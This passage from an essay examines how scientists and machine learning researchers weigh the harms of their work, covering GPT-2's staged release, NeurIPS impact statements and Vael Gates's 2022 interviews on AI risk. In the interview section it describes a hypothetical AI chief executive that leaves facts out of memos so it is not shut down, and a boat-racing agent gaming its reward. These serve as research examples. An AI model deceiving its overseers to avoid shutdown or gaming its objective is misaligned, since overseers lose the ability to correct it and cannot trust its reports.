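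Szilard's group had to give up on keeping its results secret, partly because of a misunderstanding. In the reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard said that Rabi had found a physicist in Illinois who knew the Columbia results, and Rabi had concluded that the secret was out. In fact, Szilard himself had told the physicist, who had promised not to tell anyone. George Pegram, who headed Columbia's physics department, decided to publish.

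Attitudes changed within about a year. In 1940 Szilard withheld a paper on how to build a reactor. He also asked Fermi to keep back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable material for reactors. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram persuaded him to comply. German physicists later measured carbon wrongly, abandoned it and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Also in 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journals to send uranium papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Weart dates this to about June. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of 1945, and stresses that the arrangement was purely voluntary.

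Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier, but with German troops defeating France, he now felt practically at war. Breit also expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit. The physicists had defended openness as a principle, and they gave it up when the danger became plain and they stood to lose less by secrecy. Secrecy was also practical in 1940 because few laboratories could do the experiments, whereas students copied GPT-2 in about six months.

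### When publication helps the attacker

The general case for restricting publication starts from the fact that the same publication can help both people who would misuse a technology and people trying to stop them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked what determines which side gains more. The factors include whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside the scientific community would make the same discovery anyway. Dafoe had commented on a draft of OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, so he was not a neutral observer of the dispute.

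Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI researchers had borrowed their view of openness from computer security. When someone reports a flaw in a program, the company that makes it can usually fix the flaw and send the fix to every user. Publishing the flaw therefore often helps defenders more than attackers. They said that people cannot assume the same for AI research.

GPT-2 illustrates the difference, because no software update can stop readers from believing a fake article. Platforms can try to detect machine-written text, and OpenAI's best detector was about 95% accurate on text from the full model. If a platform checks 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it will catch 95 of the fakes but also flag 495 posts that people wrote. About five out of six flagged posts will therefore be human-written. OpenAI estimated that a usable detector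 would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

Defenders of openness reply that researchers need a model to learn how to defend against it. In 2019 Rowan Zellers and colleagues trained GROVER, a program that writes fake news, and found that its largest version could recognise text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy. They argued for releasing such generators to help defend against fake news. OpenAI's results partly contradicted them, since a program that did not generate text detected GPT-2's writing better than a GPT-2 model of the same size. Researchers working on defences also need samples of a model's output more than they need the model itself, and OpenAI had published those in May.

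Openness also spreads power. If only a few companies can use the most capable models, those companies decide who benefits and which questions outsiders may study. But the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody yet has good evidence on whether open-weight models, whose parameters can be downloaded, increase or reduce market concentration.

### Marginal risk

A more precise argument for openness concerns marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, examined seven commonly cited forms of misuse and found the evidence of marginal risk weak for several of them. They proposed a method for assessing it, whose six steps appear in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings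 of a meeting convened at Columbia University. The steps can be applied in hindsight to GPT-2 and disinformation:

1. Specify the threat. Someone uses GPT-2 to produce large numbers of false news articles.
2. Assess the risk without the model. Paid human writers and simple automated accounts were already spreading false stories.
3. Assess the existing defences. Platforms tracked suspicious accounts by their internet addresses, timing and connections, whoever had written the posts.
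4. Show what the model adds. GPT-2 made text cheaper, and a person could pick out articles that readers found credible, but OpenAI found nobody using it this way.
5. Ask how hard the added risk would be to defend against. Detection by content was unreliable, while tracking accounts still worked.
6. State the uncertainties. Nobody outside governments could see what state-sponsored groups were doing.

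In February 2019 OpenAI had completed little more than the first step, so researchers were right to object that it had asserted a danger without demonstrating one. Their objection does not prove that the danger was small. By November OpenAI had covered most of the other steps, partly because it had delayed the release.

The method has a weakness if people use it one release at a time. The *International AI Safety Report* warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model adds little risk but the total still becomes unacceptable. If every release were 5% riskier than its predecessor, the risk would double in 15 releases without any single step looking alarming. The report's remedy is to set a tolerable level of risk first and measure each release against it. The problem could arise from reasoning like OpenAI's in May 2019, when it justified releasing the second model partly by saying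 that many people could already train something similar.

### Principle or defensiveness?

OpenAI was warning about spam and fake news, so none of the GPT-2 critics had to deny that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their objections therefore bear on the defensiveness hypothesis only indirectly, as evidence of how researchers respond when a colleague says their ordinary practices may do harm.

There is fairly good evidence that researchers objected on principle. They had organised a boycott over openness ten months earlier, and their arguments about reproducibility and countermeasures are serious. Some in the field also quickly limited their own releases. Solaiman and colleagues report that the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released GROVER in stages, that the AI company Hugging Face kept some of its models private, and that Leahy held back his copy of GPT-2. These people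 had reputations in the same field and still took the warning seriously. However, the complaint that GPT-2 was "nothing special" did not answer the warning, and critics seem to have been quick to decide that OpenAI's motive was publicity.

An experiment modelled on the study of video-game players could separate the two explanations. Researchers would read the same announcement of a withheld model, with the stated reason randomly assigned as danger, commercial secrecy or the privacy of people in the training data. Researchers defending openness should object about equally to danger and commercial secrecy as reasons, while those defending the field's reputation should object most to danger. That difference should be larger among people who identify strongly with machine learning. Readers might reasonably find one reason less credible than another, so the experimenters would also need to ask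 how likely each harm seemed.

Critics could also say what would change their minds. Lawrence changed his mind when the war turned against France. A researcher who opposes every restriction, whatever a model can do, may be holding to a principle or avoiding the question of danger. Others would have a way to check which it is if the researcher named a capability that would justify withholding a model.

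### Restricted and open models in 2026

Companies now restrict models over more serious dangers than spam. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, and then to paying users, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The news site Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September.

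Other developers still publish their models' parameters. Meta released the open-weight Muse Glimmer in August, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, urged the United States to lower barriers to open models. In September the Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro and reported that it scores 46.3 on Artificial Analysis's widely used index of model ability. The leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scores 58. If open models keep improving, restricting a closed model mainly delays wide access to its abilities, as it did with GPT-2.

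In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues used the automated search for software flaws as an example of low marginal risk, but warned that the assessment would change as models improved. It probably has changed for the strongest models. The 2019 complaint that OpenAI had shown no danger is therefore harder to make about Astra's hacking abilities, and a researcher who dismissed both restrictions as publicity would look more defensive the second time. It is still reasonable to ask for outside confirmation, because OpenAI set the threshold, ran its own assessment and sells the product.

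## The NeurIPS impact statement and who is responsible for harm

A year after OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked everyone who submitted a paper to describe the harm it might do. Thousands of researchers had to respond, including many who had never commented on AI risk in public, so their answers show more of the field than replies from its best-known members. The request also raised a question that the atomic physicists had argued about, whether people who make a tool are responsible for its use.

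### Value-neutrality and the cost of error

Value-neutrality is the view that scientists, in their role as scientists, produce knowledge or tools that are neither good nor bad, and that moral questions belong to those who use them. Teller came close to this view in 1945 when he told Szilard that inventing the bomb gave scientists no right to a say in its use. A respectable argument for it is that nobody elects scientists, and that if they let their moral opinions shape their findings, people with other opinions have less reason to trust the results. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) cites the philosopher Heather Douglas's argument that scientists have tended to embrace value-neutrality since the 1960s.

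The American philosopher Richard Rudner had already attacked the ideal in 1953. He argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. A factory needs better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of some ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make moral judgments as part of doing science, not only afterwards as citizens. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had needed to be that the first explosion would not start an uncontrollable reaction.

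Whether a laboratory should release a model depends on the probability p it assigns to the model being dangerous and on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If releasing a dangerous model would do harm L and withholding a safe one would do harm D, releasing the model does less expected harm when p × L is smaller than (1 − p) × D, which means when p is below D ÷ (D + L). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the laboratory should release the model when p is below 50%. If a wrongful release would be 99 times worse, it should release the model only when p is below 1%. The same 10% chance of danger can therefore justify opposite decisions, as in the dispute between Fermi and Szilard.

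Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people weigh the consequences. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that it is the right one, and so has still decided that the evidence is good enough. Douglas later added that scientists make such decisions long before they reach a conclusion, for instance when they classify an ambiguous tissue sample, and that a final probability does not reveal them.

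Douglas also argued that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but are not reasons to believe a claim. So a researcher may demand strong evidence of safety because a catastrophe would be terrible, but should not doubt the danger because it would embarrass the field, and a safety researcher should not believe in the danger because AI safety is an admirable cause.

Rudner's argument applies directly to machine learning papers that claim a model is safe to release. It fits less well when a paper claims that an algorithm needs fewer steps. If that claim is false, it rarely hurts anyone, and if it is true, Rudner's argument does not make its author responsible for what other people do with the algorithm. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) tries to address such cases by arguing that even purely theoretical papers can contain implicit claims about social benefit, which researchers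 should state and defend. But that would make researchers answerable only for the benefits they claim, not for every use of their work.

### How responsibility spreads

People feel less responsible for an outcome when many others share in it, an effect called diffusion of responsibility. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané demonstrated it in an experiment published in 1968. Students in New York sat alone in separate rooms and talked over an intercom, and then one of the speakers, whose voice was a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person could hear it and 31% of those who thought four others could. Many of the students who did nothing were visibly upset and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right.

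AI systems also involve many people. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, give the example of a camera system that detects intruders at a power plant:

1. Academic researchers publish a method for recognising people in images.
2. Other developers use it to train a model and add the model to a free software library.
3. A contractor trains the model further on the plant's own equipment.
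4. The plant's staff may adapt it again and decide what to do when it raises an alarm.

If the system fails badly, each group can plausibly blame another. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment and notes that poor record-keeping makes it hard to find where the failure occurred. According to *No One to Blame* (2026), the same thing can happen inside one organisation when several teams or levels of management share a decision.

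Developers often have a better excuse than Darley and Latané's students did. Any of the students could have fetched help alone, but a developer who releases a free library usually cannot stop a stranger from misusing it. The students also heard the emergency, whereas the developer may never learn what a system that uses the library did. It is therefore hard to tell whether a developer who disclaims responsibility really lacks control or is making an excuse.

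### The requirement and the reaction

In March 2018, Brent Hecht, a computer scientist then at Northwestern University, and eleven co-authors proposed a change to peer review in a post on an Association for Computing Machinery blog. Reviewers would require papers and funding proposals to discuss the harms a project might cause as well as its benefits. The co-authors hoped that disclosure would prompt reflection and research on how to reduce harms, though they did not expect researchers to prevent every one.

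NeurIPS adopted a similar rule early in 2020. Authors had to add a section on their work's ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. The section did not count towards the page limit. The chairs explained that the field's growing influence obliged it to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as benefits. They told people with very theoretical work that they could write that the discussion was not applicable.

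The penalty for a poor statement was unclear. The conference's FAQ said that reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, while the call for papers said that they could reject one on ethical grounds. Such rejections were rare. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), by Carina Prunkl and colleagues, reports that ethics advisers examined 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but had worried a reviewer. The conference, which had received more than 9,000 submissions, rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

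Some researchers protested on social media and others argued back, including Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a widely used program for recognising objects in images. He wrote on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and its effects on privacy. His departure is a small example of a selection effect, in which researchers who worry about a field's harms tend to leave it, so those who remain are less worried on average.

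Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), of the Montreal company Element AI, collected more systematic evidence in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. They circulated an anonymous questionnaire through research mailing lists and social media and received 50 replies, about three-quarters of them from people who had submitted a paper. Most of these authors had spent less than two hours on the statement, 84% had written it without help from anyone besides their co-authors, and more than 75% believed that reviewers had ignored it. Of the respondents, 56% did not think "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement.

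Some of the comments were scornful. One person wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another called the rule a burden on overworked researchers. But theorists also explained that their work was so far from any use that they could only speculate, and several respondents said they were not qualified to assess social effects. Both are reasons for objecting to the rule, and the joke about novels is a crude version of the first. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% wanted examples of good statements. Someone determined to avoid the subject would be unlikely to ask for that, although a busy person might want something to copy. The respondents were 50 volunteers, so the percentages can't be generalized to the whole field.

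### What authors wrote

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 papers that the conference published. The average statement had 169 words, and the shortest read "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, some of whose authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis. Ashurst had helped write an unofficial guide to the requirement, so she had a reason to hope it had worked, but many of the findings were unflattering.

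About 10% of the papers effectively opted out of the statement. Ashurst and colleagues found that opt-outs were less common where harm is easier to imagine, which is the reverse of what one would expect if authors skipped the statement because the subject threatened them.

| Subject area | Opted out |
|---|---|
| Theory | 25% |
| Optimization | 24% |
| Applications | 2% |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% |

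Papers with only industry authors opted out slightly less often than papers by academics (7% against 11%), though only eight industry papers opted out. Neither comparison is strong evidence against defensiveness, because the conference had invited theorists to opt out, and an author who felt threatened could write a short, reassuring statement instead.

The statements lean towards reassurance. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 words meaning "positive" in each statement and 3.6 meaning "negative". Words for strengths outnumbered words for limitations by about two to one. The researchers acknowledge that these counts are crude, because an author can imply a benefit by mentioning a medical use without using any word for "positive". Some authors may also have misunderstood the task, because similar sections in grant applications exist mainly to advertise benefits.

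Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and grouped their contents by theme. Authors often discussed efficiency (30%), bias and fairness (24%) and privacy (19%). Some mentioned only benefits, and one group wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Another group wrote that its method merely improved on existing ones and so was unlikely to help anyone misuse them. This is the argument from marginal risk, but the group gave only the conclusion.

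The authors at least implied who should act in only 24% of the sample, whether practitioners, companies, policymakers or researchers. In another 7%, they recommended some action without saying who should take it. Catastrophe and loss of control are not among the eleven types of impact that Nanayakkara and colleagues describe. The omission is weak evidence about whether the authors believed in such risks, because hardly anyone would expect one paper to cause a disaster on that scale.

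### From statement to checklist

The conference dropped the compulsory section in 2021. After consulting authors, the new chairs concluded that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. They introduced a checklist that asked, among other things, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. The chairs added one page for this and other new requirements, but authors could use it for more results instead. Ashurst and colleagues think that hostility to the 2020 rule may have contributed to the change.

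NeurIPS kept the checklist, and by 2025 its question about impacts covered both positive and negative ones. Authors who answered "no" or "not applicable" were supposed to explain why. Under the NeurIPS guidelines, the conference rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing. Authors therefore have to answer the question, but they can answer "no" and still have the paper accepted.

In 2026 the conference also has a code of ethics, which covers the effects of research on society and the environment and informs the checklist. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers to assess up to five papers each, mainly between 6 and 20 July. Ethics reviewers partly address the concern of authors who said they weren't qualified, but may also encourage those authors to assume that somebody else will notice any problem.

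### What influential papers value

The requirement is easier to judge alongside what researchers wrote when nobody asked them about harm. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Abeba Birhane's doctoral thesis, includes a study in which she and her colleagues coded the values expressed in 100 of the most highly cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, a similar machine learning conference, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences, and their agreement with one another was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

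They found that 71 of the 100 papers did not mention any need in society that the work might serve, and 98 did not mention any possible negative effect. According to *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024), the two exceptions were "abstract and hypothetical", and the papers mostly justified their methods by performance, robustness and the ability to generalise. The omission of harms is not clear evidence of defensiveness. Researchers who wanted to protect the field's image would be expected to mention its benefits to society and leave out its harms, but fewer than a third of the papers mentioned a need that the work might serve.

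In the 2020 statements, by contrast, 80% contained at least one non-negated word meaning "negative". The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Birhane's team read influential papers closely and Ashurst and colleagues counted words in all papers by computer. Still, a change from 2% to 80% is too large to come only from the difference in method. Most authors could name some downside once NeurIPS asked for one, so part of the earlier silence probably came from a convention about what belongs in a paper. It is less clear that they named the downsides that mattered. Prunkl and colleagues suggested that researchers may choose minor risks, or risks that do not threaten their own interests or their employer's.

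### Why computer scientists don't anticipate harm

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, half of them doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers and half professors. Nine worked mainly on AI, and all 20 worked on applied projects that could reach the public. All said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but none did so routinely before a problem arose. They considered these consequences when a grant application or conference form required it, or after something had gone wrong.

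Eighteen of the 20 researchers recalled unintended consequences of their own research, and 13 of those said the experience had affected later decisions. Three had abandoned a project or an idea. One changed her research topic after reading comments about her work on Reddit. A doctoral student remembered an adviser turning down an idea because people might misuse it. Many of these researchers acted on bad news about their work, whereas people protecting themselves from it would be expected to explain it away.

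The interviewees still found ways to avoid thinking about harm in advance. Do and colleagues describe four, and call them unintentional:

- **Relying on other people.** Some said that colleagues leave social questions to policymakers.
- **Relying on the ethics board.** Several trusted their university's review board to catch problems. Those boards protect the participants in a study, and American federal rules bar them from considering wider effects on society.
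- **Relying on good intentions.** Researchers who meant to help people thought their work needed less scrutiny.
- **Doubting that the work matters.** Many said their prototypes were too obscure to hurt anyone, but none could say at what stage a project would need checking.

Students and professors also relied on each other to consider the dangers. Students assumed that their advisers had already done so, while several professors assumed that students had learned how in ethics courses.

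The interviewees mainly blamed two practical obstacles. One was a lack of method and training. A new professor said, "I feel like there's a responsibility there", but felt "incredibly ill-equipped" to do anything useful about it. None of the interviewees had used the existing tools for thinking about social effects, such as prompt cards for designers. The other obstacle was pressure to publish quickly, because hiring and promotion reward papers. Both explanations are plausible, but they are also comfortable to give an interviewer because they put the fault on the system.

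One student mentioned funding directly. The student had worked on a computer vision project that made it "easier for the NSA to spy on people", and accepted this because "that is kind of why they were funding us". The student acknowledged the harm and treated the funder's purpose as a reason to stop worrying about it, whereas the defensiveness hypothesis would predict denying the harm to protect the money.

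### Engineers along the chain

David Gray Widder, then at Carnegie Mellon University, and Dawn Nafus, then at the chip company Intel, interviewed 27 people who build AI. The interviewees came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects, and all but one were men. Widder and Nafus found that engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm but thought someone else, almost always at another point in the supply chain, should deal with it.

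People who made general-purpose tools believed that those closer to the customer had more control over how the tools were used. One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making machines, whose buyer uses the pipes as gun barrels. "I don't know how I stop [harm], because I didn't make the gun," he said. An engineer who had built a demonstration of machine translation disclaimed responsibility both for the framework he used, which he had not written, and for checking for biased translations, which he expected the client who deployed the service to do. Widder and Nafus thought he was stating what he took to be a fact, not excusing himself. Their interpretation fits an honest belief about the division of labour, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning.

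Even a technical lead who knew exactly who his customers were left responsibility to others. His company made virtual-reality software for defence clients, and he said that the managers who dealt with them let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". He added that the company was improving its procedures so that he would not have to join customer conversations. This is the clearest sign in these studies of a person who preferred not to know. Even so, keeping engineers away from customers is common in software, where programmers divide a system into modules so that each can work on one part without understanding the rest.

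Other engineers worried that ethical questions would slow sales. One did not want these questions to "create a bottleneck for our customers", and another said that his company was too focused on growth for ethical AI to be a big concern. They were protecting money, but they openly ranked it above a harm they accepted was possible, rather than persuading themselves that the harm was unreal.

Some people in the same study looked for harm and acted on what they found. An engineer inspected videos that a client had supplied for "object tracking" and realised that the software would monitor garment workers who worked from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. Her team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Another team removed parts of its face-detection tool that would have made it easy to identify individuals, although anyone determined could have rebuilt them. One participant said he would like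 his employer to tell him where his software was used and for what purpose.

### Three reasons for not considering harm

Researchers who don't consider the harm their work might do may think it is not their job, may lack the skill or time, or may not want to know. Only the last reason is defensive. One person can have more than one of these reasons, but each should lead to different behaviour.

| Reason | If someone offered a free, competent assessment of the harms | Credit for good uses |
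|---|---|---|
| It is not my job | Would pass it to whoever is in charge | Disclaims credit as well as blame |
| I lack the skill or time | Would accept it | No particular pattern |
| I do not want to know | Would avoid it, or find fault only if it was alarming | Claims the credit and disclaims the blame |

Lack of skill or time is the best-supported explanation. Do and colleagues heard about these problems from junior and senior researchers in several fields, and Abuhamad and Rheault found that authors asked for examples and guidance. The increase in statements that mention a downside also suggests that many researchers will think about harm when prompted, though a few minutes' thought may not produce much.

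"It is not my job" has nearly as much support, especially among the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed. Some researchers interviewed in 2022 said the same about alignment, although about two-thirds of researchers in one survey held creators responsible for harm. This view is harder to interpret because it is sometimes correct and always convenient. Someone who consistently believed that methods are value-neutral would take neither credit when a hospital used their method nor blame when an army did. The NeurIPS statements used positive words somewhat more often than negative ones, which hints that some researchers were not consistent. But the difference is small, and it could be because some researchers confused the statements with grant applications.

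The evidence for not wanting to know comes mainly from single remarks, such as the defence contractor's, but this does not show that the motive is rare. People seldom notice their own motivated reasoning, so an interviewer who asks why they ignored a danger will mostly hear the other two reasons. The interviewers also tried not to make people feel accused. Do and colleagues, for example, introduced unintended consequences as a new topic in computer science and asked interviewees about their colleagues' habits as well as their own. This helps people talk freely, but it also removes the threat that would provoke a defensive reply. A better test would be to offer researchers a free assessment of their own projects and count how many declined to read it.

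## Ninety-seven interviews with machine learning researchers, 2022

The NeurIPS statements dealt with the ordinary harms that a particular paper might do. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, presented the argument for existential risk from AI to 97 AI researchers in individual interviews. Very few of them already knew the argument in detail, so the interviews mostly recorded first reactions. If researchers dismiss the risk mainly because they have never heard the argument, many should have shifted their views when they heard it, whereas researchers protecting themselves should mostly have looked for faults in it.

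### How Gates ran the interviews

Gates found 92 of the 97 interviewees among people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Gates chose the other five from outside recommendations because their opinions about safety seemed especially useful to hear. In a June talk, Gates (2022) explained that the first email left out the risks of advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample. The email described a study of how active researchers see AI and its future, and gave two sample questions, one about AI's largest benefits and risks.

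According to the project's *Interviews* page, Gates picked the 92 at random, but only the choice of whom to email was random. Gates recalled that fewer than 5% usually replied, which implies more than 1,800 invitations. Gates also thought the people who accepted were unusually friendly and sociable, or wanted the payment, and had time to spare.

The interviewees were also young, with a median age of about 30, and 38 of them were doctoral students. Most (87) were men, and about two-thirds worked only in universities. Few could have had decades of work to reconsider, so the interviews provide little evidence about the threat to self-image that Bengio has described in his own case.

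Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates began with the interviewee's own work and their hopes and worries about AI, and then moved to three main questions:

1. **Advanced AI.** Gates described systems that could do every job people now do, such as an AI chief executive or an AI scientist, and asked whether they would ever exist and when.
2. **Alignment.** Gates imagined telling the AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Interviewees then judged the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.
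3. **Instrumental incentives.** This was Gates's term for the subgoals in the argument from instrumental convergence. The AI chief executive needs people to approve its plans on the basis of a one-page memo. It notices that they shut it down when the memo contains certain facts, so it leaves those facts out. Nobody programmed it to survive, but it can't make the profit if someone has switched it off. Interviewees judged the argument that highly intelligent systems will have such incentives, and that this is dangerous.

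Gates was not a neutral interviewer. In the June talk Gates said there was a very good possibility of dying early because of advanced AI, and in the interviews often argued back when someone raised an objection.

The date also affected the answers. The interviews came before a run of stronger models in April and May 2022 and before ChatGPT appeared that November. Gates's main example of a capable system was GPT-3, a text generator that few people outside the field had used. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, and some researchers mentioned the war. Gates thought it might have made them more receptive to talk of existential risk, but it also gave them a more immediate catastrophe to worry about.

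### What the researchers said

Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang, with help from Gates, tagged the recurring answers in the transcripts, and Maheen Shermohammed analysed the tags. Gates did not ask everyone every question, so the totals differ between questions.

| Answer | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI will exist eventually | 73 of 97 (75%) |
| Advanced AI will never exist | 21 of 97 (22%) |
| The alignment argument is valid | 55 of 95 (58%) |
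| The instrumental incentives argument is valid | 55 of 91 (60%) |
| Had heard of AI safety | 76% |
| Had heard of AI alignment | 41% |
| Potentially interested in alignment research | 13 of 55 (24%) |
| Changed their mind on something during the interview | 24 of 58 (41%) |
| Reported a lasting effect on their beliefs after five to six months | 42 of 82 (51%) |
| Reported a new action at work after five to six months | 12 of 82 (15%) |

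Of the 73 who expected advanced AI, 32% thought it would take less than 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said longer and 28% gave a very wide range. The shares add up to more than 100% because some people gave more than one answer.

The figures for the two arguments overstate how convinced the researchers were, because the analysis counted anyone who called an argument valid at any point. At least 18 people called the alignment argument both valid and invalid in the same conversation, and at least 15 did the same with the instrumental incentives argument. Some were presumably thinking aloud about an idea they had just heard for the first time. The tagging was also "somewhat haphazard", according to the project's own analysis, and the taggers knew whose answers they were reading.

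The people who answered "never" mostly said they could not see advanced AI emerging from current progress. Others told Gates that human biology or creativity was special, or that a machine would need a body. These are reasons to doubt that advanced AI will arrive. The alignment argument concerns what would happen if it did, so a person could consistently expect that it will never arrive and still accept that it would be dangerous. In practice, people who expected advanced AI were more likely to accept the alignment argument, though the correlation was modest (0.28, where 1 is perfect).

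That may mean people are reasoning backwards from a conclusion, since someone who wants to dismiss or affirm the risk will tend to judge every premise the same way. Or people who doubt such machines may find it hard to take a question about them seriously.

### The common objections

The most frequent objections do fairly well on the tests for telling substantive replies from defensive ones. Each contradicts some step of the argument and depends on something researchers could investigate.

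| Objection | What it denies | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal progress in AI will solve the problem | That the problem will last until systems are powerful | Whether control improves as fast as ability |
| People have alignment problems too | That misaligned AI would be much worse than misaligned people | How much power AI systems gain, and how alien their goals are |
| Developers will test systems first | That a dangerous flaw would get past testing | Whether systems behave the same in tests as in use |
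| Designers will choose a better objective | That the stated goal will differ harmfully from the intended one | How often careful designers still get it wrong |
| Perfect alignment isn't needed | That small errors in a goal are dangerous | How harm grows with the size of the error |
| People or other AIs will supervise the system | That it could escape correction | Whether a supervisor can catch a more capable system misleading it |

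Gates's talk gave an example relevant to the fourth objection. Designers wanted a program to win a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. It found a corner of the course where it could circle endlessly, collecting bonuses, and never finished the race. The designers had made an ordinary mistake about what their reward would encourage. Sceptics can fairly answer that the designers noticed the mistake at once and that it hurt nobody.

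Gates also replied to the second objection, arguing that most people have little power over others and resemble one another in biology and culture, whereas an AI might have much more power and stranger goals. Neither side had much evidence in 2022.

Seventeen people said that deliberate misuse of AI worried them more than misalignment, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous. Someone could hold either opinion and still accept the whole argument.

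### Replies that look defensive

Some of the answers Gates described in the talk did not engage with the argument. Many researchers were frustrated by the public's picture of AI, and some objected that the situation was nothing like the Terminator films. Others said that AI would not become conscious. Gates's scenario contained neither a hostile robot nor a conscious one. Researchers might well answer this way to defend the field against a bad public image, or because they had met the idea only in films.

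Many researchers also assumed that governments, companies or society in general would keep the problem under control. Similarly, the engineers Widder and Nafus interviewed accepted that AI could do harm but left it to others to deal with.

Interviewees' comments about their field don't look defensive. Gates asked some of them what attitudes they would like their colleagues to have, and 41 gave a usable answer. Eighteen wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety, 13 thought AI was overhyped, and 10 would have changed nothing. People protecting the reputation of machine learning would be unlikely to tell a stranger that their colleagues cared too little about safety, though it is easier to criticise colleagues than oneself.

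### Two transcripts

Eighty-three researchers agreed to share anonymised transcripts, which a later survey also drew on. In one transcript, *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22* (2022), a computational neuroscientist gave mostly substantive answers. The neuroscientist doubted that existing methods would lead to general AI, because researchers did not understand what their networks had learned and tiny changes to a picture could make a network misidentify it. The neuroscientist also warned that rapid growth proves little because "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential". The neuroscientist blamed the networks' problems on the field's incentives, because companies pay for small gains in performance and most conference papers only show that a new method beats its competitors.

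When asked about alignment, the neuroscientist said "I completely agree" and doubted that a company or a society could ever settle on one clear objective for such a system. On instrumental incentives, the neuroscientist thought it ridiculous to give an AI chief executive the sole goal of profit, but accepted that simple goals have bad consequences in large systems. The neuroscientist expected these consequences to be "much, much, much worse" with general AI.

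The neuroscientist was unusually direct about a possible motive. While explaining their scepticism about building ever larger models, they added that it was not the kind of work they wanted to do, "which is maybe biasing my response". According to Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, people seldom notice such influences. The neuroscientist suspected one, but it was a preference about research style, unrelated to the field's reputation.

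The answers about responsibility are harder to interpret. Early on, the neuroscientist said that they would be happy to see some kinds of general AI, and that "my work is hopefully contributing to something along those lines". Half an hour later, when Gates asked what would persuade them to work on long-term risks, they replied that their field was not really contributing to the problem. Someone who did not want to know about the dangers of a technology would take credit for it and deny contributing to them.

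But the two statements can be reconciled. The neuroscientist hoped for machines much like ordinary people, while the danger in Gates's story came from a powerful system with a badly chosen goal. Gates agreed that computational neuroscience was unlikely to contribute much to that danger. The neuroscientist also named evidence that would change their priorities, such as signs that such systems were close or that their own work was making matters worse. They thought people who understand these algorithms have "a duty to stand up to these types of problems", then said they had their own interests and would get to it eventually. At the end they said the interview had not particularly changed their mind.

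Another interviewee was sharper in tone. Readers commenting on the first transcripts under Gates's post quoted this researcher asking whether GPT-3 could pursue any goal. The researcher said it behaved like a crowd of personalities because it had learned from the writing of countless people, and asked whether the others would get in the way if one of them wanted to kill everyone. Gates suggested training a model on one person's writing, if there were enough of it. The researcher replied that this would take a vast amount of text, and asked whether Gates had "any scope of understanding for how much text that is".

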